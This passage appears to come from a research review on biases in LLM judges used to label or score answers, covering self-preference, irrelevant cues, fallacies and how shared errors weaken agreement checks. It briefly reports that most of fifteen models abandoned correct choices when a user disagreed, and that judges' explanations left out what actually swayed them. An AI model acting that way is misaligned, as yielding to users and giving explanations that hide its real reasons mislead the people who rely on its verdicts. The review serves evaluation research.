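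Judges also tend to give their own answers higher scores, as *MM-JudgeBias* found. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this isn't always a bias, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes one way to tell, which is to use tasks with checkable answers. If a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong, the answer's quality can't explain the preference.

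A judge may favour text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence for this. This bias would resemble the human liking for typical text described in the theory section, so a judge with it could not correct annotators who share it.

Asking a judge to explain its verdict doesn't reliably expose a bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added irrelevant labels to pairs of answers, such as dates of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30% on factual questions, in favour of the newer label. None of the judges' explanations mentioned the labels.

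### Recognising a fallacy and committing it

Judges are also prone to human-like fallacies, as Malberg and colleagues showed for language models in general. In *CogBias*, elements known to mislead people shifted the models' judgments by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. A judge that would commit a fallacy itself can still be useful if it detects that fallacy in someone else's answer.

Results from the previous section suggest that changing the question can reduce judges' errors. Given labelled examples, one version of Mistral-7B was much better at identifying the more biased of two answers than another version was at choosing the sound one. GPT-4 also made far fewer errors when Zhong and colleagues told it which bias to look for. But in both cases somebody already knew which fallacy was involved.

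A judge can identify an error without lowering the score enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared LLM judges with experts who marked students' maths solutions. In two of its examples, the judge identified the student's main mistake but still gave too high a score. A developer may therefore do better to ask directly whether an answer contains a particular fallacy than to ask for an overall score and hope that the judge marks the answer down for it.

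### Why shared errors matter

Suppose an annotator and a judge each pick the wrong answer in 30% of comparisons, and a developer keeps only the labels on which they agree. How much this filtering helps depends on how often both are wrong about the same comparison.

| Both wrong | Labels kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent errors) | 58% | 16% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% |
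| 30% (identical errors) | 100% | 30% |

When they share more errors, they agree more often and the check corrects less. A developer who takes high agreement as proof of a good judge would prefer the judge in the last row, which corrects nothing. The method of Horter and colleagues has the same weakness. If the judge also favors vivid detail, it will give vivid answers low bias scores, and the biased labels will keep their full weight.

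Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. Five judges that are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 84% of the time if they err independently, but only 70% if they all make the same mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that averaging cannot remove an error that the judges share. Models from different companies may still share errors. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's and Llama's labels agreed more with each other (0.62) than with those of unaided people (0.47 and 0.44).

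By contrast, Jain and colleagues gained from combining AI and human judgments because the two made different errors. They accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and used a majority vote of human raters elsewhere. This was right 89.3% of the time on the full set of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the human majority. When the raters could see evidence on screen, the combination reached 91.3%, though those raters may also have had more practice.

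Social pressure can also lead judges and annotators to make the same mistakes. Most of the fifteen models in Wu's experiment usually gave up their choice when a user disagreed, so a judge that sees the user's opinion may reward agreement, as some people do.

### What each route needs

| Route | Requirement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the labelling task | Annotators who are still available | Cannot repair labels already collected |
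| Using an LLM judge | Evidence that its errors differ from the annotators' | Misses biases that both share |
| Using known answers | Questions with a reliable answer key | Says little about taste or unfamiliar biases |

Companies that employ annotators can change the task, but researchers who work with public datasets usually can't. Access to annotators matters most for questions of taste, because only the annotators can say whether they would stand by a choice after reflection.

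A judge can check labels that have already been collected, but a developer needs to measure how often it is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for a judge's true and false positive rates in its estimates. For example, suppose a judge flags 80% of biased labels and 20% of sound ones. If it flags 40% of a dataset, the share of biased labels is (40 − 20)/(80 − 20), or one third. The calculation doesn't show which labels are biased, and the developer can measure the two rates only on labels already known to be biased or sound.

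Known answers are therefore useful mainly for checking the other two approaches. A developer can use them to test whether rewording a question reduces errors, or whether a judge fails on the same questions as people. Training on rewritten pairs and penalising agreement require a similar check, because the developer must first know which feature or belief is causing the errors.

The labels used to measure accuracy can themselves mislead. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports a study of people who labelled medical images with and without AI help. The help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the dataset's own labels. When the researchers also scored the work against an independent radiologist's answers, a different personality trait had the strongest link with accuracy, and in the opposite direction.
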